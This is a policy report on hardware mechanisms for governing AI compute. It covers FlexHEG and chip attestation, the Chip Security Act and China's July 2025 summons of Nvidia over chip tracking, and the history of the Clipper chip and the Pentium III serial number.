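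The change is sensible engineering, but it removes one of the main attractions of the memo's scheme, which was that governments could avoid intrusive inspections. The later version includes inspections as well as a new processor in every chip.

The memo also predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A proof of concept was already under way in August 2024. According to Petrie and colleagues, its builders were using off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 a unit and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use, which can help identify a chip's workload. They also set out a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to build a version that would work with leading AI chips. Their estimates for its four main projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining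 the results. If combining them went smoothly, deployment might take two to four years.

In April 2026 Ansari still classed both designs as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. This is compatible with the earlier demonstrations if "working" means able to resist a serious attacker. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), from the same month, also reports that full governance by the chip itself is not yet available for most hardware, although existing technology can already protect a model's weights.

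### What Ansari's survey recommends

Ansari compared 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The survey rates each by its most advanced publicly described version and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. Some mechanisms fall into more than one category because their simpler versions are closer to use.

| Readiness | Examples |
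|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, embedded off-switches |
| Speculative | Multi-party control of training runs, limits on networking built into chips |

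Ansari then considered which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a wider treaty and self-regulation by companies. Most of the key mechanisms for a treaty need further research or are speculative. The ones that are ready mostly depend on a government's authority over its own companies, which its treaty partners don't have. Inspectors are available now and have a long record in nuclear agreements, but watching a data centre continuously would take a great deal of labour.

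Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware because even a state would struggle to open and modify thousands of chips. The hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, which will mostly look for flaws in firmware, and for well-funded private groups. It should also leave traces that inspectors can find if a state tampers with the chips.

Tamper evidence is enough for reporting but not for enforcement. Petrie and Aarne explain that a tamper-evident enclosure can support claims about what a chip has done, because an inspector can reject reports from a chip with a broken seal. Guaranteeing what a chip will do in future requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets control. If Ansari is right about what engineers can realistically achieve, the early FlexHEG devices should report on training runs and leave enforcement for later. Ansari also suggests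 using an enclosed guarantee processor for verification in international agreements.

### What one public break would do

If researchers published a video of themselves opening a FlexHEG enclosure without triggering its defences, the freed chip would be almost harmless by itself. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it would take about 3,200 years to reach the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Passing the cap in 100 days would require opening about 11,600 enclosures, so a slow and expensive method would pose little immediate danger.

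One compromised chip could still do damage out of proportion to its own computing power. If the researchers had also extracted its signing key, they might be able to save a half-trained model, restart an entire cluster and send the model back in through the compromised chip, labelled as the product of almost no computation. The other chips would accept the false log and begin counting again. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model meant to stay within the system. In Petrie's other design, as with the firmware licence, opening one chip unlocks only that chip, but theft of the issuer's signing keys would do far more damage. The main design builds the matching public keys permanently into the silicon, so nobody could replace them on chips already sold.

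A secret flaw could be worse than a published one. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to show why. Give the agreement a value of 1 to each state, and let *W* be the value of winning an AI race. Let *r* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and *q* the probability that the first state to cheat wins. Losing counts as zero. Cheating does not pay as long as

*W* × (1 − *r*) × *q* < 1

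If *W* is 1.5 and *r* is 0.1, the agreement holds while *q* is below about 0.74. If quick detection keeps *q* at 0.5, the expected value of cheating is 0.675, so both states comply. But if one state discovers a software flaw that secretly frees all its chips while its rival's remain capped, *q* might rise to 0.8. The expected value of cheating would then be 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable. The inputs are guesses, but enforcement has a real disadvantage here, because a state gains more from a bypass when enforcement binds its honest rival more effectively.

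An agreement based only on reporting would give the cheating state less of a lead, because its rival could respond with unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie point out the danger that both sides could then begin a very fast race. Publishing a flaw also reduces the cheater's advantage, because everyone learns of it at once and the states can issue a fix. The firmware's expiry date would force owners to install the fix, unless the flaw also let them ignore that date.

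A government might hope to abandon enforcement after a break and keep the chips' reports. Whether it could do so depends on what had failed:

| What fails | Enforcement | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| The enclosure wipes its keys but does not disable the chip | Fails on that chip | Survive, because the chip can no longer sign and inspectors can investigate its silence |
| An attacker extracts one chip's key | Fails on that chip and perhaps on others that trust it | Become unreliable for the chip and for any work it handled |
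| A firmware bug produces false counts | Fails on every affected chip | Become unreliable until owners install a correction, and past reports remain doubtful |
| Someone steals enough approvers' keys to sign new firmware | Fails wherever owners install the forged firmware | Survive only if separate, trustworthy code reports which firmware is running |

The guarantee processor both enforces the rule and writes the reports, so the fallback is least dependable after the failures that would affect the most chips. Embedded security blocks would provide an even weaker fallback. In the main design they hold no private key, so attackers have no key to steal, but the blocks also cannot sign statements. Petrie suggests adding a signed audit log later. Until then, a regulator would have to rely on the chip's ordinary attestation, if it had any.

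Evidence from outside the chip would survive much better. Inspectors could still visit data centres, compare serial numbers with a registry and measure electricity use. But a government that had believed the 2024 memo would have seen no reason to set up a registry or train inspectors. Aarne and Petrie now say that a FlexHEG system could do without a registry only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof, its rules blocked every violation and nobody needed to worry about other chips. A single public break would show that the devices were not perfectly tamper-proof, and building the missing institutions would take years.

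As with a flawed usage log, the damage would also depend on what the scheme's sponsors had promised. If two rival states had accepted the enclosure in place of inspections, each would wonder how long the other had known about the flaw. Aarne and Petrie think that trust could recover if neither side had gained too large a lead, and that a state caught cheating could offer more intrusive inspections to help restore it. Such inspections would be difficult to negotiate if both states had joined to avoid inspectors.

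The designers no longer recommend going straight to sealed chips that enforce international rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes starting with the attestation features that cloud companies already use, along with locks, seals and cameras. Governments might then require stronger versions for sensitive exports, and only later rely on them in an agreement with rivals. The designers expect people to find major flaws early on, when a failure would embarrass a cloud company or an export regulator but would not upset the balance between two powers.

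## The Chip Security Act and China's objection to chip tracking

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, roughly matches the gradual approach that FlexHEG's designers now favour. It would make the US Commerce Department require checks on whether exported AI chips have ended up in China or another forbidden destination. It would be a minimal first step, because it would not limit what the chips compute. But in July 2025, before any committee had approved the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and cited American calls for chip tracking as a reason to suspect the company's products.

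### What the bill would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. In June 2026 he proposed adding a heavily revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, and it applies only when someone exports them or transfers them abroad.

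Commerce could accept several kinds of check:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements by an American company, or by another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed replies from the chips to a trusted server, using software or firmware
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

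The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but no chip signs them, so a cloud provider might comply without using any on-chip feature. Commerce could also set different rules for different regions and buyers, perhaps accepting audits in one country and requiring timed replies in another where smuggling is more common.

The duty to report diversion has changed since 2025. The original bill would have required a licensed exporter to tell Commerce promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The amendment only allows Commerce to require reports, but the reports could cover more cases. A company might have to notify Commerce whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to repair the fault. That would include a chip that stopped replying,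 which an exporter would not have had to report under the original bill without credible information of diversion or tampering.

Another clause deals with kill switches and with geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under the clause, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce may still be free to require them, and the amendment preserves its other powers under export control law. The clause also doesn't forbid Nvidia from building a kill switch.

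### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

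The original bill required chips to carry location verification mechanisms within 180 days of enactment. The committee's version allowed a year. Its mechanisms had to reliably verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", according to the passages that *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes. A company that can show its chips never left its control may satisfy that requirement without giving their coordinates. The committee's version also listed on-site audits among the acceptable mechanisms.

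Huizenga's June amendment kept the one-year deadline but put a study in front of it:

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year, following a study by Commerce |
| What the checks must show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone to a forbidden country |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licensed exporters | At Commerce's discretion |
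| Study of stronger mechanisms | Includes verifying workloads and altering smuggled chips | Omits both |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | At Commerce's discretion |

The changes to the study of stronger mechanisms matter most for China's reaction. As introduced, the bill would have required Commerce to study ways to verify what a chip was computing and ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, for example by shutting them down remotely. The U.S. House of Representatives' revised draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, deletes both items and contains a version of the clause on kill switches.

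The amendment still provides for later additions. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue final rules by the end of that year. It would complete a first study of improvements by the end of 2028 and repeat the study every year until 2031. It would have two years after each study to require the improvements it thought appropriate, so new requirements could arrive as late as 2033.

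These studies must cover protection against tampering and any other method that Commerce considers suitable for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". They must also estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat each method at scale. It is sensible to have this estimate before relying on a mechanism, and few proposals for on-chip governance include one. But "unauthorized use" is broad enough that a foreign reader could take it to cover licence checks or workload limits.

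Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that all this is too slow and that the audits need only be "periodic", which doesn't require them to be unannounced. The second objection is a good one, because if an auditor comes on the same day every year, a smuggler who ships the chips abroad the day after a visit has a year before anyone notices. If visits come at random, once a year on average, there is about a 56 per cent chance of one within 300 days of the shipment. The alleged DeepSeek scheme, in which workers waited for an inspection before dismantling the servers, relied on knowing when the inspection was over.

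### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The annual defence bill attracts lawmakers who want to pass other measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add three export control measures to it, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's protest. Interest grew in November after allegations about Jensen Huang's dealings with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the House speaker, Mike Johnson, on a growing consensus for limiting chip exports.

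Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony. Politico called the endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills. One would block sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

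The House's text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reports in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) that the bill caps chip shipments to China at half the volume supplied to customers in the United States and requires licences to be refused for the most advanced chips. The article does not mention tracking. The expectation that the final law will include the Chip Security Act therefore rests on the leaders' agreement. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill, and the president had to sign it.

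### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster recalled that when Nvidia's representatives discussed the technical questions in private, however, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

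Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing. The company did not respond when asked to confirm the account. But the account is easy to believe, because Nvidia had been demonstrating a location feature since late 2025 and was about to require many of its foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence.

The two statements may not conflict. Nvidia could easily write software that locates the chips of honest customers, while the association might doubt that any software could reliably locate the chips of a smuggler who controls the machine. The bill's standard falls between these, since it asks for reliable verification but only by techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. If timed replies did not work, Commerce could fall back on audits, which companies and governments have long carried out. The objection that the requirements are infeasible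 was therefore stronger against the 2025 bill, which required location verification and did not mention audits.

Security is a more serious concern. The amendment directs Commerce to consider whether stronger mechanisms might introduce "new vulnerabilities". A timed reply needs a path from an outside server to the chip, and some operators keep their clusters off the internet so that no such path exists. The firmware that signs the reply has access to the chip's key, so a bug in it could expose the key, on which every other claim depends. Software experts whom Reuters consulted believed Nvidia could avoid weakening its chips, but even then, every extra piece of privileged code needs testing and maintenance for as long as the chip is in use.

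Even if the chips are secure, the records about them could be stolen. Commerce would have the power to keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. An intelligence service that stole the register would learn where America's allies keep their largest AI clusters and who runs them. A register that listed only serial numbers and countries would be less valuable to a thief, but also less useful to an investigator who needed to know which building to visit.

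### CSET's advice to try several methods first

The most careful independent assessment of location verification is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. A method that does well on one of these criteria can do poorly on another. An inspector on site can read serial numbers directly, but weekly visits would be expensive. A video inspection is cheap to repeat, but the person holding the camera decides what to film.

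CSET concluded that timed replies to a centralised set of servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be the most robust and feasible arrangement. It rated timed replies above other ways of locating a chip, and above inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to send chips in by post. Timed replies also cost less than inspections in the long run, because inspection time grows with the number of chips, while the same servers can check many more. CSET described the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

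CSET thought a location system would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it found that the system's "significant shortcomings" reduced its effectiveness and net value, and complained that these had received too little attention.

A calculation shows why CSET speaks of leads rather than proof. Suppose smugglers have diverted 2 per cent of a million exported chips, and a tracking system flags 90 per cent of the diverted chips and 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 18,000 smuggled chips and 9,800 legitimate ones, so about a third of the flags would be false. If smugglers had diverted only 0.1 per cent, the same system would flag 900 smuggled chips and 9,990 legitimate ones, and more than nine in ten flags would be false. These error rates are invented, and CSET acknowledges that nobody knows the real share of smuggled chips. A regulator who treated every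 flag as a violation might accuse mostly honest customers.

CSET advised that if regulators wanted location checks, they should let each company choose its own method at first. After a test period, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security could make the best method compulsory or leave the choice open. CSET also wanted one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommended that a certified third party run the servers, whereas Nvidia currently runs Fleet Intelligence itself.

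The amendment fits the first part of this advice fairly well. It lists several methods and lets Commerce vary them, but it allows only a year before the final rule, including the 210 days for the study. That leaves little time to learn how a method performs against people trying to defeat it. A longer trial would also be better for credibility, because Commerce could reject a company's timing software if it failed a declared test and continue with the others. Once Commerce has made the software compulsory everywhere, a failure would force the government to defend its own judgement as well as the software.

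Leaving the choice to companies also has a drawback, because a company that would rather not find smuggled chips can pick the method least likely to find them. Commerce would learn more from the trial if it hid some test chips where they weren't supposed to be and compared how many each method detected.

### China summons Nvidia

The first public test of how a foreign government would react came while the bill was still in its early stages, and involved the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed within US export limits so it could sell it in China. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that it would grant licences, and prepared to resume sales.

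On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. In a public statement, the regulator said that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips. It added that American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry tracking and positioning functions before export, and that American AI experts had revealed that tracking and remote shutdown technology for Nvidia's chips was already mature. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents.

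The statement contained no technical evidence, such as a suspicious circuit, a piece of firmware or an unexplained network connection, and it did not name the experts. The regulator's public case consisted of what Americans had proposed and what they had said was possible. The regulator listed the location checks lawmakers wanted alongside remote shutdown, as though the two belonged together.

The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, replied more fully in a company blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in control would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack, and cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption scheme of the 1990s, as a warning. He also rejected the comparison with phones that owners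 can locate or erase remotely, saying that those features are optional software that the user controls.

Reber was addressing Washington as well as Beijing. His claim that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches was meant for Chinese customers, and his claim that chips should not have them was meant for American lawmakers. Addressing both made commercial sense, but neither audience had much reason to take Nvidia's word. The Chinese regulator could not verify that a chip with tens of billions of transistors had no kill switch, and supporters of the bill knew that Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China.

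Reber's distinction also allowed for location checks. A customer who installs open software and can remove it has consented to it, and Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence on those terms four months later. Software that a customer must install to buy the chips is harder to call optional, even if it works the same way.

### What happened to sales

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Later that month news outlets reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause production. Nvidia's accounts show the effect. It sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The next quarter ended four days before the summons, and Nvidia sold none to customers in China in that quarter because of the American licence requirement. In the following quarter, H20 sales were only about $50 million,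 though the United States had granted some licences.

The security allegations do not fully explain the missing orders. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, attributed them to geopolitics and growing competition in China. Beijing wanted its companies to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also said in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which probably did not help sales of the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. A general fear of American hardware among Chinese officials could explain that instruction, but so could a wish to protect Huawei.

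By December 2026 the market had not recovered. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington allowed into China case by case, and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although sales of less advanced chips there still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. American and Chinese restrictions both contributed, so nobody can say how much of the loss the Chip Security Act caused. The bill did give the regulator a public reason for its suspicion, which Beijing could use without giving anything up.

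### Why a location check looked like a kill switch

The Chinese regulator's reading had some basis. The version of the bill public in July 2025 began with location checks and then directed Commerce to study ways of altering smuggled chips. Two 2024 proposals, CNAS's staged rollout and Petrie's firmware licence, had described a similar sequence in more detail. A Chinese official who read them would have seen the first step presented as useful partly because it prepared for the next.

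Supporters of a minimal start like a narrow feature because they can add to it once it has proved itself, and buyers fear it for the same reason. A narrow feature reassures buyers most if the seller promises never to expand it, but the seller then gives up the stronger mechanisms that a minimal start was supposed to lead to.

China's objection also shows that a feature can lose credibility before it is released. The Chinese regulator distrusted the intentions of the United States, which might require Nvidia's location software. Nvidia had not yet released the software, no law required it, and no flaw in it had come to light.

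An ambitious start would probably have met at least as much resistance. If Congress had proposed kill switches outright, the regulator would not have needed to link them to tracking, and Nvidia could not have denied that lawmakers wanted one. The H20 affair therefore suggests that a small first step has less diplomatic advantage than its supporters hope, at least with a rival, but not that an ambitious one would be better.

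### What might reassure a foreign buyer

A legal ban on kill switches seems the obvious answer to China's objection. The July 2025 draft already had a clause about kill switches two weeks before the summons, but a draft in a congressional office would hardly have reassured anyone in Beijing. Even if enacted, the clause would only establish what the section does not direct Commerce to do. A ban, by contrast, would make it illegal for a company to sell a chip that someone other than the owner could disable, whether through the original design or a firmware update. Employees who knew of a hidden switch could then cite the law, and the maker would risk prosecution.

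Congress could repeal the ban, and a rival would assume that intelligence agencies might ignore it. The ban would probably persuade companies in friendly countries more than the Chinese government. It would also prohibit offline licensing and sealed chips that enforce limits on foreign customers, so anyone who saw location checks as the first of several steps would have to give up the later steps or accept a temporary ban. If the ban expired in five years, buyers would know roughly when they might face further controls.

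Fleet Intelligence's agent is open source, but buyers can't learn from its code what the firmware or the silicon can do. Nvidia could publish the firmware that signs location replies, and buyers could compile it and compare its hash with the one the chip reports. But the chip would be reporting on itself, so a buyer who suspected the hardware would have no reason to believe the report.

Putting the timing function in a small separate device would make it easier to examine. The buyer could take some of the devices apart, monitor their traffic and confirm that they had no connection capable of stopping the main chip. But if the device can be safely detached, a smuggler could leave it in Singapore and move the chip elsewhere. To prove where the chip is, the device needs a signature from the chip's own key, so the buyer would still have to trust part of the chip, though a smaller part than if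 the chip did the timing itself.

Joint control could help most with countries that import chips legally. Malaysia, for example, might run the timing servers on its territory, keep the detailed records there and send Washington only the alerts. The amendment already directs Commerce to propose flexible approaches for countries whose laws restrict moving data abroad. Firmware updates could also require signatures from both Malaysia and the chipmaker, so that neither could add a restriction alone. An unrelated dispute might then delay urgent security fixes.

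The same arrangement makes little sense for China while the checks are meant to keep chips out of China, because Beijing would be helping to enforce a restriction against itself. China also gains nothing from location checks on chips it may legally buy, since nobody needs to prove that an H20 sold to a company in Shanghai is still there. A Malaysian cloud provider might accept the checks in return for quicker licences, but a Chinese provider would take on the risk without that benefit.

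Joint control would suit an agreement that limited both sides, in which China also wanted reliable information about American data centres. The Chip Security Act cannot provide that information because it exempts every chip in the United States. If the two governments ever negotiate such an agreement, years of using location checks to enforce export controls may have made the technology more reliable but left Chinese officials less willing to trust it.

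## Two withdrawn chip features of the 1990s: the Clipper chip and the Pentium III serial number

When Nvidia denied in 2025 that its chips had backdoors, it cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Clipper was an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in 1993, with a built-in way for police to decrypt the calls it protected. The plan was ambitious because the hardware was supposed to guarantee that access from the start. Six years later, Intel took a much smaller step by giving its Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. Intel decided to drop the number after little more than a year, and the government had given up on Clipper and its successors by the end of the decade.

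### Keys in escrow

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it in return for a large government order.

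The NSA's design relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented Clipper as a voluntary scheme that would protect private calls while preserving lawful wiretaps. It was meant to work like this:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a secret key. The key had two parts, and two separate agencies each stored one of them.
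2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a session key for that call only. Each chip sent a short data field containing its serial number and a copy of the session key, encrypted with the chip's own key. A further key, shared by all compatible chips, encrypted the whole field.
3. Police with a court order recorded the call and the field, and used the shared key to read the serial number.
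4. They showed their authorisation to both agencies, which handed over their parts of that chip's key.
5. The police combined the parts, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

Each part of a key was useless without the other. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, while DES, the public standard of the time, used 56-bit keys, so an eavesdropper had 2<sup>24</sup> (about 17 million) times as many possible keys to try with Skipjack. For anyone who trusted the government with the keys, Clipper offered better protection than most products on sale.

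Splitting each key was less secure in practice than on paper. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which handled the government's standard for these chips, responded to critics in its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). One critic pointed out that the second agency to enter its part of the key during manufacture could also read the first agency's part. NIST acknowledged that the designers had not originally planned for control by two parties, and said that administrative rules would have to provide it. Another critic noted that anyone who obtained a chip's key could decrypt everything the device had ever sent or would send, and NIST again relied on procedures to guard against this.

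NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. With 10,000 devices in use, running it would cost $1,600 a year per device. Each device sold for over $1,000.

### Opposition before anyone published a flaw

NIST had asked for comments on a draft of the standard in July 1993. It received 298 from companies, trade groups and individuals, nearly all opposed to the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had forwarded 225 of these, and most repeated its arguments, so the total is better evidence of the group's organising than of public opinion. In a poll of 1,000 Americans that Time (1994) published in March 1994, 80 per cent opposed Clipper after the pollsters described it to them. Few respondents had probably thought about the chip before, and the description may have influenced them. But two-thirds also said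 that protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps.

In January 1994 more than three dozen cryptographers and experts on security and privacy also urged President Clinton to abandon the plan, in a letter that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (1994) coordinated. The organization's internet petition gathered more than 47,000 signatures, according to the press release *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*.

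Many people who wrote to NIST wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step toward banning other encryption. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose laws to limit encryption. Some officials had wanted such laws. Two months before the Clipper announcement, FBI director William Sessions sent the White House a briefing from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department (Sessions 1993, *Encryption*). The briefing argued that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, so legislation was necessary.

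The briefing's reasoning was sound, because a criminal who could buy a telephone without escrow had no reason to buy one with it. A voluntary Clipper would therefore catch only careless criminals, unless it became so common that people used it without thinking. Its opponents feared a compulsory one. The government may have been sincere when it assured the public that Clipper would be voluntary, but in doing so it gave up the compulsion that its own experts thought the scheme needed.

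Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected that they could not check Skipjack because it was secret. NIST replied that independent experts had examined the cipher, and that it should stay secret because publishing it would let companies sell devices that used Skipjack without escrow. The secrecy depended on the chip's resistance to reverse engineering. NIST estimated that the chip would resist specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years, which is a short time for a national telephone system.

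### The flaw and the government's reply

In 1994 Blaze showed that users could defeat Clipper's guarantee of police access. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the finding did not expose anyone's calls. It was a problem only for the police, so users who disliked escrow might have welcomed it. NIST also argued that the technique was too slow for ordinary telephone calls, a point Blaze's draft had already made.

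But NIST added that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could nullify the access feature. The White House had not mentioned this limitation in 1993, when it said that the technology preserved the ability to intercept criminals' calls. If it had described Clipper as a modest obstacle, Blaze's paper would have confirmed an official estimate instead of embarrassing officials who had promised more. NIST also said that anyone who wanted to avoid escrow would more likely use a different device. This was a reasonable defence of the chip's engineering, but in making it NIST conceded what critics had been saying about the whole policy.

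### Why key escrow failed

Few people bought Clipper devices. Blaze recalls that AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on the system. In his notes to a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, he adds that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes what the administration tried next. In July 1996 it announced a revised scheme called key recovery, in which trusted private companies would hold the keys instead of federal agencies. In October it offered to raise the export limit from 40-bit to 56-bit encryption for two years for companies that promised to build key recovery into later products. These companies had to show progress every six months or risk losing their licences. Eleven companies, including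 Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop the technology, and more than 40 others joined.

Key recovery would work internationally only if other governments accepted it. In a 1997 policy paper, the OECD, a group of 29 mostly wealthy countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Jarvis and Martin place the end of the policy around that time, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration promoted key recovery until 1998. The US government then relaxed its export rules so that ordinary products could use strong encryption. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, when it no longer had an escrow scheme to protect.

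The standard lasted much longer than the policy. In January 2015, NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (2015) recommended withdrawing it because the government no longer approved its cipher. It was withdrawn on 19 October 2015, according to the catalogue page for NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including officials, company executives and campaigners, to find out why the policy failed. Most pointed to the technology industry's argument that foreign customers would refuse products whose data the US government could read. None named Blaze's finding as the decisive cause. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Richard George of the NSA gave more weight to court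 rulings against the export rules and to public anger about privacy.

The interviews are not conclusive, because eleven people were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and officials may prefer to say that they lost to an economic argument rather than to a researcher with a test device. The interviews also explain why the government gave up on key escrow in general, not why so few people bought Clipper. Blaze thinks the 1994 paper may have hastened the chip's end, but that the chip would have failed anyway. Software could encrypt calls at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware.

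The later key recovery scheme is better evidence of why Clipper failed than anyone's memory. It did not need a secret cipher, it took the keys out of federal hands, and the flaw Blaze found in 1994 was in a different design. If secrecy, federal control of the keys or that flaw had been the main obstacle, key recovery should have done much better. It failed too, and what the two schemes had in common was that American authorities could obtain the keys to a foreign customer's data.

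Nobody tested whether foreign customers would accept a different arrangement. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, suggested to Jarvis and Martin that the keys to products sold in Turkey could have stayed there, under the control of Turkish courts. This resembles the idea of letting Malaysia run the servers that check the location of chips on its territory. Baker recalled that nobody relied on the NSA for market research, so "nobody looked too closely" at industry's claim that escrow would ruin exports.

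### A serial number in every Pentium III

The Pentium III serial number did far less than the Clipper chip. Intel put a unique number in each processor during manufacture, and a program could read it with a single instruction (Gladman, *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, 1999). In a March 1999 briefing, Intel told computer makers that companies could use the number to keep track of their computers, and that online shops could use it as an extra check alongside a password (reproduced in The Register, *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs*, 2000).

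Intel planned the serial number as a minimal start, with more security features to follow. The briefing called it a "first step" in addressing the internet's security needs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*, Intel planned to establish the identity of the machine in 1999 and lay a foundation for further security features in 2000.

The Pentium III serial number was weak evidence of identity because the chip didn't sign anything. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to a national identity card that shopkeepers were not allowed to see, so they could only ask for the number and accept whatever the customer said. A website could not tell whether software on the computer had replaced the number with a false one. Attestation on a modern AI chip avoids this problem because the chip signs what it reports.

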